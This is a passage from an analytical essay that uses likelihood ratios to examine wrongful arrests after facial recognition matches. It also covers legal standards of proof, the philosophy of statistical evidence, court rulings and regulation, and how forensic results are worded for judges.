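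In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A software search for the man produced a "93% match" with Robert Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe the search used an officer's photograph of a computer screen showing the footage. They say the sergeant who reported the match did not pass on the number of candidates the software returned or their scores.

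About two months after the incident, an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Unlike the consultant in Detroit, she had seen the man herself, so her choice could have added evidence. But she could have been just as sure if Dillon only looked like him.

Dillon lives more than 300 miles away, and the manager had described the man as a regular customer. The detective had asked about number-plate camera records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. Dillon had told the detective by phone that he had never visited the city and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the detective gave the judge none of this. Prosecutors dropped the charge weeks after the arrest. The local police and the Jacksonville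 sheriff's office declined to comment to ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026).

In Orlando, police were looking for a man who had left two hotels without paying. An officer put a still from body-camera video through FACES, Florida's shared face search system, and used the result in a six-photo line-up. A hotel company employee picked an old booking photograph of Beau Burgess. Hoodline's *Botched Face ID Over Theme Park Tab Gets Orlando Man Hauled Off* (2026) reports that Burgess had timecards placing him at work nearly 70 miles away. Burgess also says his appearance doesn't match that of the man in the video, who had no visible leg tattoos. Prosecutors dropped both cases, but an internal review found that the officers had broken no policy.

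Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, had counted 14 wrongful arrests by April 2026, at least seven of which involved a line-up like these. Courts have not always sided with the people arrested. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her after a false match and a line-up. The ACLU supported her lawsuit with a brief on how such line-ups mislead witnesses, but the judge ruled for the defendant without a trial in August 2025, according to the ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver*.

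### Matches passed on as new evidence

A match can also seem to gain support when one police force repeats it to another. In June 2022 someone used a stolen credit card to buy two purses for more than $8,000 at a shop near New Orleans, according to the lawsuit described by Fortune (2023). A detective ran the footage through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, which matched it to Randal Reid, who lived in Georgia.

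The detective's sworn statement attributed the identification to "a credible source", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, and did not mention face recognition. A detective in Baton Rouge then used that identification to get a second warrant, for a similar theft. Anyone who saw both warrants could have thought two investigations had independently led to Reid, but both relied on the same search. The second identification had a likelihood ratio of 1, because the Baton Rouge detective would have received the same name whether or not Reid was guilty.

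Reid had never been to Louisiana, and phone records later placed him in Georgia. He spent six days in jail before his lawyer pointed out that he didn't look like the man in the video. The sheriff's office settled with him for $200,000 without admitting fault. It had also obtained warrants for two other people over the same theft, again citing "a credible source", and then withdrawn them.

Yu and Wessler describe how a single match reached police in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator told police in the first county that someone had used face recognition software to identify the suspect as Kimberlee Williams, of Oklahoma. The investigator told police in the other two only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought they looked similar. Williams spent six months in jail.

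Angela Lipps's case began with a fake ID that a woman had used at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in a neighbouring city ran the photograph on the ID through face recognition software, which returned a picture from Lipps's social media. Even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the ID, not who had used it at the banks.

According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective took the lead from that investigator and requested a warrant without investigating thoroughly, although Lipps's build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the footage. Police arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025. She spent about six months in custody, partly while Tennessee courts dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. Prosecutors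 dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after bank records put her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case. But Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city's former police chief had already acknowledged "investigative errors" and said that the police should not have used the face recognition tool. Her lawyer told Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, that the police have still not formally cleared her.

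In Britain, Thames Valley Police asked another force to arrest Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a search matched him with security footage. His solicitor, Gould, describes the case in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Choudhury lived more than 100 miles away and had no convictions. The police had his photograph, by then over four years old, only because they had wrongly arrested him once before. Gould believes that the officers who reviewed the match noticed only that both men looked Asian. Choudhury spent almost 10 hours in custody before officers came to interview him and quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. He is now suing, and Gould's account presents Choudhury's side of the case.

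### Giving contrary evidence its own weight

Evidence in a suspect's favour has an LR below 1, which multiplies the odds in the same way. Suppose that after the face search, but before anyone considered where he lived, Dillon had a 5% chance of being the man in the restaurant. The table assigns invented probabilities to the facts his lawyers allege. Each probability allows for the evidence above it.

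| Evidence | Probability if Dillon was the man | Probability if he wasn't | LR | Chance that he was the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | | | | 5% |
| The manager picks him from the line-up | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 6.2% |
| The man is a regular customer, 300 miles from Dillon's home | 2% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.33% |
| No camera recorded his vehicles in the county | 40% | 99.5% | 0.4 | 0.13% |
| No scar is visible on the footage | 70% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.09% |
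| He denies it | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.08% |

The final chance is about one in 1,200. According to the complaint, the judge who signed the warrant heard only about the 93% and the line-up. A reader who mistook the 93% for a probability and gave the line-up a likelihood ratio of 10 would put the chance above 99%.

Most of the difference comes from the regular customer. The scar counts for little because a blurred image might not show it, and the denial counts for even less because most guilty people would also deny it. Dillon's lawyers say the plate search indicated that his vehicles were not in the county. That is a little too strong, because cameras don't cover every road, and he could have travelled in someone else's car. An analyst who had already lowered Dillon's prior because he lived far away would have to leave the distance out of the table.

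A detective who would have treated a sighting of Dillon's car as evidence against him has to treat the lack of one as evidence for him. Before the result is known, the possible outcomes must average out to the current probability:

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

With the probabilities in the table and a starting chance of 5%, a sighting would have raised Dillon's chance to 86%, and there was a 3.5% chance of getting one. No sighting lowers it to 2.1%, and there was a 96.5% chance of that. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is the starting 5%. If the police count a sighting but ignore the lack of one, this evidence can only strengthen the case against him.

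An alibi rarely has an LR of zero. Suppose a timecard like Burgess's has a 2% chance of showing a guilty man at work, because a colleague clocked in for him or the record is wrong, and a 70% chance of showing an innocent man there. Its LR is about 0.03. Even if the police had wrongly given the line-up an LR of 10 and reached a 34% probability of guilt, the timecard would have lowered it to 1.5%. Video of him at work would be a stronger alibi because it is harder to fake.

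The same method works for a photograph that the search failed to return. Suppose that if Robert Williams had been the thief and the search had returned his old licence photograph, it would also have returned his current one 70% of the time. Suppose the figure is 20% for an innocent man who resembled the thief in one photograph. The LR for the missing photograph is then 30% divided by 80%, or about 0.4, which lowers a 5% chance that he was the thief to 2%. Detroit's analysts must now record how many other photographs of the person the search missed, under the agreement described in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024).

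A search that finds nobody can slightly raise the probability that a person found later is the offender. Before the face search, the detective in Dillon's case had looked through booking photographs and the county's register of sex offenders without identifying anyone. If those records had a 30% chance of including the offender, and the detective would have recognised him 80% of the time, the failure cuts the chance that the offender is in them from 30% to 8%. Everyone outside the records becomes 1.3 times as likely as before to be the offender, including Dillon if he wasn't in them.

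### What a suggestion does to the person who checks it

Police forces often rely on a human reviewer to catch a false match, but the reviewer may show automation bias, accepting a computer's answer in place of their own judgement. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes, can then affect the rest of the investigation.

Dillon's lawyers allege that even professional face examiners make errors about 30% of the time in simulations of this work. If examiners wrongly rejected 30% of correct candidates and wrongly accepted 30% of look-alikes, an examiner's agreement would have an LR of 70/30, or about 2.3, which would raise a 5% chance to 11%. But the 30% figure doesn't show how much of the error comes from the computer's suggestion. Measuring that would take an experiment in which some examiners knew what the software had returned and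 others judged the same pairs of faces without knowing.

Suppose such an experiment found that examiners who had heard "93% match" accepted 90% of correct candidates and 70% of look-alikes. They would miss fewer offenders, but the LR for their agreement would fall from 2.3 to 1.3. A police force might see its examiners agreeing with the software more often and think the software had improved.

The arrests show how easily a suggestion can reach the person who is supposed to be checking it, but they can't be used to measure this effect, because they became known only after something had gone wrong. Detroit police told the security consultant about the face recognition lead before her line-up. Dillon says the detective phoned him while looking at his booking photograph and the footage, and that when he described his scar, the detective answered, "I'm convinced it's you." If that is right, the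 detective had made up his mind before the line-up and the number-plate search. Of those two, only the line-up went into the warrant application.

Choudhury's case comes closest to a comparison. Officers who reviewed the match on paper accepted it, but those who met him rejected it almost at once, according to his solicitor. The second group could also see his face in person, so their better judgement can't be attributed to less bias alone.

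### Carelessness, concealment or bad arithmetic

Police agencies have a simpler explanation for these arrests, which is that officers broke the rules. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, told ABC News that its training is "unequivocally clear" that the system is only an investigative tool. It said results "are never 'matches'" and that any officer who made an arrest based on a result alone was solely responsible. Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist quoted in News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026), said investigators can avoid mistaken arrests by applying proper standards before seeking a warrant.

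Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Checking where each person was at the time of the crime could have prevented the arrests of Robert Williams, Reid, Dillon, Lipps, Choudhury and Burgess. Concealment also mattered, if the allegations are true. A judge who knew that Reid's "credible source" was a computer program, or that Dillon lived 300 miles from a restaurant where the offender was a regular, might well have refused a warrant.

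In the cases of Williams, Dillon and Burgess, officers followed the face search with line-ups that misled them, and carelessness doesn't explain why they trusted the results. Orlando's policy, which Right on Crime quotes, forbids officers to act solely on a face search and requires the agency's own "identity determination". The review that cleared Burgess's officers suggests that a line-up built around the match was enough to satisfy this policy, though an internal review may be lenient. Officers who read a rule requiring more than the match won't learn from it that such a line-up adds almost no evidence. In 2026, Florida legislators proposed a law requiring independent grounds for suspicion before such a line-up, but neither version of the bill got a hearing.

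Training may be part of both explanations. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, evidence from the Williams lawsuit exposed failures to train detectives in basic investigation and legal requirements as well as in using the technology.

The known cases probably make diligence look more effective than it is, because innocent people with little evidence in their favour are less likely to be cleared and appear on a list of wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler list four people whom police arrested for crimes far from where they lived, and distance is easy to check and hard to explain away. An innocent look-alike who lives two streets from the crime and spent the evening alone has no such evidence. A careful, honest detective could investigate him for weeks, find nothing in his favour, and still be left with a match and a line-up. The suspect would then depend on someone knowing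 that the two together give him a 6% chance of being the offender, not 34%.

### Why the known cases give no error rate

The ACLU's count of Americans wrongly arrested after a false face match rose from 14 in April 2026 to 15 in June, when it published *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). News4JAX reports that Dillon's attorneys put the number at "more than two dozen" since 2019, but it doesn't explain the difference. The ACLU's 15 also leave out Alain Vizcay Osorio. A federal judge in Kentucky allowed his lawsuit to proceed in November, ruling that police can't arrest someone on an uncorroborated match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A Jacksonville father described in Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) also appears to be missing from the count.

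The true number is probably higher, since people can't report a false match they never hear about. Reid's warrant did not mention the match, and Orlando police at first denied using face recognition on Burgess, according to Right on Crime. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty.

We can't calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many arrests followed a face search. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,500 such arrests, but only 0.01% of 150,000. The number of searches is a poor substitute for the number of arrests. Florida police were running about 8,000 searches a month in FACES when Ankney described the system in *Taking Pictures in the Dark*, but many searches produce no useful lead and many leads never result in an arrest. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by all searches would therefore make the technology look safer than it is for the people police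 arrest.

Police forces could supply the missing data by recording every search, whether anyone followed up the result, and how the case ended. The share of leads that proved correct would also give the line-up example a measured starting point in place of the invented 5%.

The case for the technology has the same gap. Right on Crime, which supports restrictions on line-ups, calls AI "immensely valuable" to the police but gives no count of the crimes it has helped to solve. New Orleans's police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, supports using the technology "with boundaries". After ten detainees escaped from a jail there, a private camera network's face recognition system helped the police recapture one of them, according to Biometric Update. That search had an advantage over those that led to the wrongful arrests, because the police already knew whom they were looking for and could check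 the identity of anyone they caught.

Even a lead that is usually wrong can be useful when the police have nothing else. If it raises the probability that someone is the offender from one in a million to 5%, that is a large gain. Detectives who check 20 such leads against addresses, work records and phone locations can expect one to be right. The other 19 people need never know that the software returned their names, provided the police make those checks before they arrest anyone.

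## Deciding what a match permits police to do

A lead with a 5% chance of being right is worth an hour of checking, but few people would think it justified an arrest. The two steps differ in the harm they do if the person is innocent, and in the harm of not taking them if the person is the offender. An analyst can report the probability that someone is the offender, but the police or a judge must weigh those harms.

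### The costs of acting and of waiting

Let p be the probability that the person is the offender. Let A be the harm that a step does to an innocent person, and B the harm of not taking it against the offender. Taking the step has the lower expected harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)A, which is the same as

p > A / (A + B)

The table applies this to someone with a 10% chance of being the offender. The units of harm are invented, and only the ratio of A to B affects the threshold.

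| Step | A | B | Threshold | Expected harm of acting at 10% | Expected harm of not acting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check his work records | 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.9 | 5 |
| Search his home | 30 | 60 | 33% | 27 | 6 |
| Arrest him | 100 | 100 | 50% | 90 | 10 |
| Convict him | 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 900 | 10 |

The last row follows the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

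B depends on what else the police could do. Failing to arrest a murderer tonight does great harm if he is about to flee, but much less if detectives can check his alibi in the morning and arrest him in the afternoon. The timecard in the alibi example would show a guilty man at work 2% of the time and an innocent man 70% of the time. If a suspect's probability of guilt is 10%, there is a 63% chance that the timecard will show him at work, which would lower that probability to 0.3%. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 27%, which is still too low for an arrest given these harms but makes the next check more worthwhile.

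Urgency can greatly lower the threshold for an arrest. If a kidnapped child will die unless the police find the kidnapper, B might be 20 times A, and the threshold would fall to about 5%. Justice Robert Jackson similarly wrote in his dissent in *Brinegar v. United States* (1949) that he would try to uphold a roadblock that stopped every car to find a kidnapped child, but not one set up to catch a bootlegger.

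A system that shows only "match" or "no match" has already applied a threshold, and whoever set it could not know whether a detective would use the result to check a timecard or to make an arrest. This is a good reason for the system to report the strength of the evidence and leave the decision to someone who knows what is at stake.

### What the legal standards require

American law has three main standards for acting against a suspect. Reasonable suspicion allows an officer to stop someone briefly, and requires specific facts that point to crime. Probable cause allows an arrest or a search warrant. For searches, the Supreme Court described it as a "fair probability" in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Police don't need to meet any of these standards to read a public record or ask questions that a person is free not to answer.

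McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) surveyed more than 150 federal judges about the probabilities they attach to these phrases. The averages were about 30% for reasonable suspicion, a little under 50% for probable cause and about 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Individual judges differed considerably. When Judge Jack Weinstein polled his colleagues in Brooklyn for *United States v. Fatico* (1978), their figures for reasonable doubt ranged from 76% to 95%, and some declined to give one. These surveys are old, and a judge's answer to an abstract question may not predict a ruling. But if the averages are roughly right, a 10% probability is too low even for a stop.

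Courts have refused to adopt such numbers. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court said that probable cause can't be reduced to percentages. Police had found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom admitted owning the drugs, and the Court upheld the arrest of one of them. The Court thought it reasonable to infer that the men were in the drug business together, so each man's chance of being guilty could be higher than the one in three it would be if exactly one were responsible. The three people whom Google named in Chatrie's case had no such connection, so *Pringle* is a poor precedent for arresting everyone on a short list. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), a closer precedent, the Court held that police with a warrant to search a bar could not search a customer merely because he was there.

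Laurence Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), objected that a jury that convicts at a stated 95% probability of guilt announces that it accepts a one in 20 chance of punishing an innocent person. Orin Kerr's *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* (2012) makes a more practical objection. A judge sees only what the police put in the warrant application, and relies on intuition to notice what is missing. A number would draw attention to the evidence included. The "93% match" in Dillon's case supports Kerr's worry, although that number was not a probability. A court can decline to set a threshold and still benefit from knowing whether the probability is 1% or 60%.

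#### Searching a place and arresting a person

The same list can justify a search without justifying an arrest. Police need probable cause against a particular person to arrest them, but to search a place they need a fair probability that it contains evidence, even if its owner is innocent. *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure* argues that some courts have confused these two standards.

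In the geofence example, Google's coverage was 30%, so there was a 30% chance that its data included the robber's phone and a 1.6% chance that each of the 19 devices was the robber's. A judge could find 30% enough for a warrant but 1.6% far too low for an arrest.

The article's main example is an arson attack in Denver that killed five members of the Diol family. A camera had recorded three masked figures. Tower dumps and two geofence warrants failed because so many devices were in the neighbourhood. Detectives then asked Google who had searched for the family's address in the 15 days before the fire. They reasoned that the attackers must have looked up a house in such a dense subdivision. Google returned five accounts, one of which belonged to a member of the family. The others led police to the three people whom prosecutors charged.

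Suppose that, when the list arrived, the detectives were sure only that at least one of the four remaining accounts belonged to an attacker. The chance that any given account did would then have been at least 25% on average. That would be a weak basis for arresting four people, but it could reasonably support a further search of their records. Using later warrants, investigators found text messages between two of the suspects that revealed a motive. One of the two suspects had been robbed of his phone and wrongly believed, based on a phone-tracking app, that it was in the Diols' house. The Colorado Supreme Court upheld the investigators' reliance on the keyword warrant.

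### Why a high probability may not be enough

So far the problem has been that a match leaves the probability too low. Legal philosophers are puzzled by a different kind of case, where the probability is high enough but a finding against the person still seems wrong.

L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) gave the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable*. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, with no other evidence. A civil claim needs only to be more likely true than not, and there is a 50.1% chance he didn't pay. Yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose. If he did, the organisers could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

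The Blue Bus problem comes from a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A bus forced a woman's car off the road at night, and she sued the only company licensed to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that it was not enough for the odds to favour her claim. In the version that philosophers discuss, one company runs 80% of the buses in town and there is no other evidence. In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992), Gary Wells found that people were far less willing to hold the company liable on traffic figures than on the word of a witness who was right 80% of the time, although they thought the company about equally likely to be responsible in both cases. Unlike people who neglect the base rate in the taxicab problem, Wells's volunteers understood it but still would not act on it.

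If the plumber's profile is rare enough, his match raises the same puzzle of whether it would be right to convict him with no other evidence. With a match probability of one in a trillion, and the pool and database from the earlier example, the formula for a single hit gives a 99.9999% probability that he is the source.

#### Sensitivity

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, proposed that the missing quality is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not hold it if it were false. A belief that the blue company's bus caused the accident is insensitive if it is based on the company running 80% of the buses, because that figure would be the same if another company's bus had caused it. A belief based on a witness's testimony is sensitive, because a witness who saw another company's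 bus would probably have said so.

They argued that courts should value sensitivity for its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If a court will hold a spectator liable because most of the crowd didn't pay, buying a ticket won't protect him, so the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy one.

A lone DNA match does well on this test. If the plumber hadn't left the blood, his profile would almost certainly not have matched. But that is also true at a match probability of 1 in 10,000, when he has only a 1% chance of being the source, so sensitivity can't replace calculating the posterior odds. The result also depends on how the belief is worded. "The person the search returned is the source" is insensitive if the search would have returned someone anyway, as a face search without a threshold does. The match to McCoy fails the test, because he would have cycled past the house in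 Gainesville three times even if somebody else had burgled it.

#### Causation

Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence must be causally connected, in an appropriate way, with the fact it is supposed to prove. When a witness testifies that the bus was blue, a blue bus going past caused that testimony. The bus company's market share did not result from the accident, so a jury that relied on it would be right only by luck.

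The DNA match also seems to satisfy Thomson's account, because if the plumber is the source, his bleeding on the window frame caused the laboratory's result. The geofence record can satisfy it as well, since the robber's phone was in the circle because he went there to rob the bank. But each phone on that list had only a 1.6% chance of being his, so even if a causal connection is necessary for a conviction, it is not sufficient.

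#### The probabilist reply

Probabilists hold that the standards of proof are probabilities, and that the examples mislead because real cases always include more information. David Kaye argued in *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher and Other Stories* (1979) that a claimant's failure to produce better evidence is itself evidence. If the organisers can't find evidence against this spectator from a ticket seller, a camera or a gap in the fence, the probability that he gatecrashed may well be below 50%. Some probabilists would accept the verdict against him if the example excluded every such doubt by stipulation.

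This reply is strongest when the match is the only evidence. The plumber's 99.9999% drops to 10% if the laboratory's chance of a false match is 1 in 100,000, as in the earlier example, and his radiator job could still explain the blood. If detectives searched his phone, van and finances for a link to the break-in and found nothing, that result has an LR below 1. The probability of guilt in a case with "no other evidence" therefore depends on whether anyone looked for it.

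English courts have taken a similar approach. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld a robbery conviction that rested on DNA from the door handle of the victim's car, with a match probability of one in a billion. The court held that no rule prevents a jury from convicting on a DNA match alone, but it told judges to ask, among other things, whether there was an innocent explanation for the DNA, whether the object was connected with the crime and whether the defendant had any link with the area. The answers affect how likely it is that an innocent person left the DNA.

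The probabilist account therefore explains more about lone matches than its rivals do, though Wells's results suggest that it doesn't capture everything people want from a verdict. The argument about incentives also has force before trial, because if police may arrest people for resembling an offender, obeying the law doesn't protect them from arrest.

### The rules on arrests after a match

The clearest American ruling so far came on 6 November 2026, in Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective in Florence, Kentucky. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. ID Tech reports that, at this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated clearly established law. Meredith saw "good reason" to think no judge would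 have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling only allows the case to continue. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the detective denies wrongdoing. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's decision. As worded, the ruling would forbid an arrest based on even a very strong match alone. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a top score between 0.85 and 0.90 meant a 96% chance that the match was the right person if coverage was 50%. But police rarely know the coverage or have test results that fit their footage, and checking where the person was is usually easy. Until police can support such a figure, a rule with no exception for strong matches is reasonable.

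The word "uncorroborated" does not specify what counts as corroboration. Porcha Woodruff lost her case against a Detroit detective because, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge found that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The carjacking victim had picked her from a line-up after the face search. Police in Dillon's case make the same defence, replying that two witnesses, not one, chose his photograph, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. But the same resemblance may have misled both witnesses, and in the earlier example a pick of this kind had an LR of only 1.25. A court that counts such picks as independent support may find probable cause where there is almost none.

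Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, police may not arrest anyone on a face search alone, or on a face search followed by a line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they may hold the line-up. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

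These rules order the steps correctly but don't specify how strong the other evidence must be. Raising the probability that a lead is the right person from 5% to 50% takes a combined LR of 19. If the line-up contributes 1.25, the independent evidence has to contribute about 15. Evidence that the suspect's payment card was used at the shop that day might be strong enough, but a home address in the same city would not be.

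#### "Investigative lead only"

Many police forces have a weaker rule that a face match is only an investigative lead. According to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*, developers also tell police in nearly every user agreement to treat matches as starting points. The article covers a murder case in which a judge held that Clearview AI matches were not probable cause.

Officers do not always follow these rules. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence had such a policy when its detective arrested him. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 of 23 police departments with detailed records had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Those 23 departments were not a random sample, and most American departments keep too few records for anyone to check. A Nevada lawsuit alleges that police in Reno have made thousands of unlawful arrests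 on face matches because nobody trained them properly, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The case began when a casino's system flagged one customer, and no court has established that there were thousands of unlawful arrests.

Requiring officers to tell the judge about the match would make violations easier to catch. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. But disclosure doesn't guarantee that a judge will weigh the information well. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who found no probable cause to hold a suspected drunk driver after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to help write the report. Whether software drafted a report is a separate question from how strong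 its evidence is.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if police use them to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. It also classifies most systems that identify people remotely from their faces as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document accuracy and design for human oversight. An assistant that told a detective how much weight to give a match could well count as a system for evaluating evidence.

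The Act also bars police from taking a decision that harms someone legally based solely on the result of a face search of recorded footage. The word "solely" has the same weakness as "uncorroborated". The Act generally requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. Two confirmations may be weaker evidence than they appear. If each reviewer has heard "93% match" and agreement from such a reviewer has an LR of 1.3, as in the earlier illustration, their combined LR is at most about 1.7, and lower if the same resemblance fools both.

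Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for police systems until as late as December 2027.

#### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, an expert witness must meet the reliability requirements of Evidence Rule 702, but those requirements don't clearly apply when a party offers a computer's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a face recognition result but only "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

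Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the latest draft, the party offering the output would have to show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. That party would ordinarily need an expert and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. The application requirement could matter a great deal for face searches, because a system tested on good passport photographs may be unreliable on a dark video still.

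The rule is not in force and may never be. After mixed public comments, the advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend it yet. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence, a trial lawyers' association feared the rule would apply to routine location data, and others worried about the price of experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

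Even if the rule had been in effect, it would not have protected Osorio, Dillon or Williams from arrest. The federal rules of evidence govern trials and do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, and prosecutors dropped all three cases before trial. Before an arrest, people in their position are protected only by what the police find out and tell the judge.

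## Wording the report so that readers use it correctly

A judge deciding whether to sign a warrant usually knows about a match only from a police officer's written account. Even if every figure in that account is accurate, the judge can still mistake a 10% chance for near certainty.

In the earlier face search example, a candidate from a pool of a million had an LR of 100,000 and, once the police had ruled out the rest of the gallery, a 10% chance of being the person in the image. An analyst could report this result in five ways:

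| Format | Example | What it tells the reader | How readers misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR as a number | "The score is 100,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show different people." | How far to move the odds | "He is 100,000 times more likely to be the person than not." |
| LR in words | "Very strong support for the same person" | The rough size of the LR | "It is very probably him." |
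| Posterior | "There is a 10% chance that he is the person in the image." | The answer, for one pool and no other evidence | As a measurement that doesn't depend on the pool |
| Expected innocent matches | "For every true match like this, we expect nine innocent ones." | Why the match is not enough by itself | "Nine others would match, so it proves nothing." |
| Posteriors for several pools | "33%, 10% or 3%, depending on the pool" | How much the answer depends on the pool | By picking the row that suits the reader's case |

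### Numbers or words

Many laboratories translate LRs into words. The best-known scale comes from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), which tells examiners in its 2015 guideline to settle on a number first and then choose the matching phrase. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this scale. The last column here adds what each LR would mean for one person from a pool of a million.

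| LR | Wording | Chance that the person is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | 0.0002% to 0.001% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | 0.1% to 1% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong support | 1% to 50% |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | Over 50% |

An examiner can therefore correctly report "strong support" for a proposition that is at least 99% likely to be false. The phrase describes the evidence, but in ordinary speech it suggests that the proposition is probably true.

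The same phrase can also stand for different numbers. According to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026), "very strong support" meant an LR of 100 to 10,000 in ENFSI's face comparison tests for examiners. A reader who sees only the phrase can't tell which scale the examiner used.

Verbal descriptions work worst when the evidence is weak. Martire and colleagues (2013) told some people that forensic evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt, and told others the equivalent likelihood ratio of 4.5. People given the number became slightly more inclined to think the suspect guilty, as they should have, but people given the words became less inclined to. Researchers call this reversal the weak-evidence effect. In a second study, Martire and colleagues (2014) found it in 64% of people who saw only the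 words, 32% of those who also saw the whole scale, and 13% of those who saw only a number.

Weak evidence can substantially change a suspect's probability when that probability is in the middle of the range. An LR of 5 raises a 20% chance to 56%. A detective who reads "weak support" as evidence in the suspect's favour would lower that probability instead.

Examiners also choose words that are too strong. Aggadi and colleagues reanalysed tests in which human face examiners had judged pairs of images known to show the same person or different people. They used the spread of the examiners' answers to place each pair on a scale of apparent support, then calculated the likelihood ratio (LR) at that point, which is how many times more often same-person pairs fell there than different-person pairs. In the ENFSI tests, the pair with the strongest result had an LR of about 50, yet 47 of the 60 examiners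 who judged it called the support "very strong" or "extremely strong".

The tests included deliberately difficult images, and likelihood ratios in tests from other providers reached 264 and 506. The results also describe the examiners as a group, so an individual examiner may do better. But Aggadi and colleagues are right that nobody should attach phrases developed for DNA to a face comparison without first measuring what examiners mean by them.

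*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends giving the number first and treats the words as optional. That order seems right. The words can help a reader who doesn't know whether a likelihood ratio of 500 is large, but only the number can be multiplied by the prior odds.

### What readers do with a large LR

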